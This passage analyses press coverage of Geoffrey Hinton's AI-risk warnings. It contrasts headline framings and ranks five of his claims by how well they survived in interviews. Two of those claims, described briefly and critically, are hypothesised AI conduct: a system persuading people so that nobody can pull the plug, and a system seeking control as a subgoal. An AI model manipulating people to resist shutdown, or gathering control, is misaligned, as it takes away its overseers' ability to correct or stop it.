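Bartlett's podcast episode is titled "I Tried to Warn Them, But We've Already Lost Control!", according to The Singju Post, but in it Hinton says he is hopeful because people are still the ones making these systems. Huxiu's article has two titles. In the longer one, the window for regulation may be only a year or two. In the shorter one, which appears at the top of the article and is much more frightening, humanity may have only a year or two to prepare.

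### Which claims came through best

A handful of interviews can't show how often the press as a whole dropped each claim. Measuring that would require a content analysis, in which several people check a large sample of reports against the same list and compare their answers. In the versions compared here, the order is fairly clear.

1. **Persuasion.** It appears on the NewsHour, on *60 Minutes* and on *Firing Line*, three and a half years after EmTech. Interviewers invite it whenever they ask why nobody can pull the plug, and Machiavelli and the two-year-old are hard to forget. The part that tends to go missing is any reason for a machine to use the ability.
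2. **Knowledge per connection.** Three of the four interviews from 2023 have the same two numbers and the same inference from them. The argument fits into two sentences, so there was little for an editor to cut. Its weakness, that chatbots have read vastly more than any person, was missing from the start.
3. **Control as a subgoal.** This did very well when Bennett asked for it and badly otherwise. It takes three steps, and without the middle one it sounds like science fiction.
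4. **Pooling.** The image survived and the mechanism didn't. It is the best established of these claims, so viewers got a sound argument in a form they had no means of checking.
5. **Immortality.** None of the four interviews from 2023 includes it. It answers no question that a presenter is likely to ask, and "So we've got immortality, but it's not for us" needs an explanation of weights before it is anything more than a good line.
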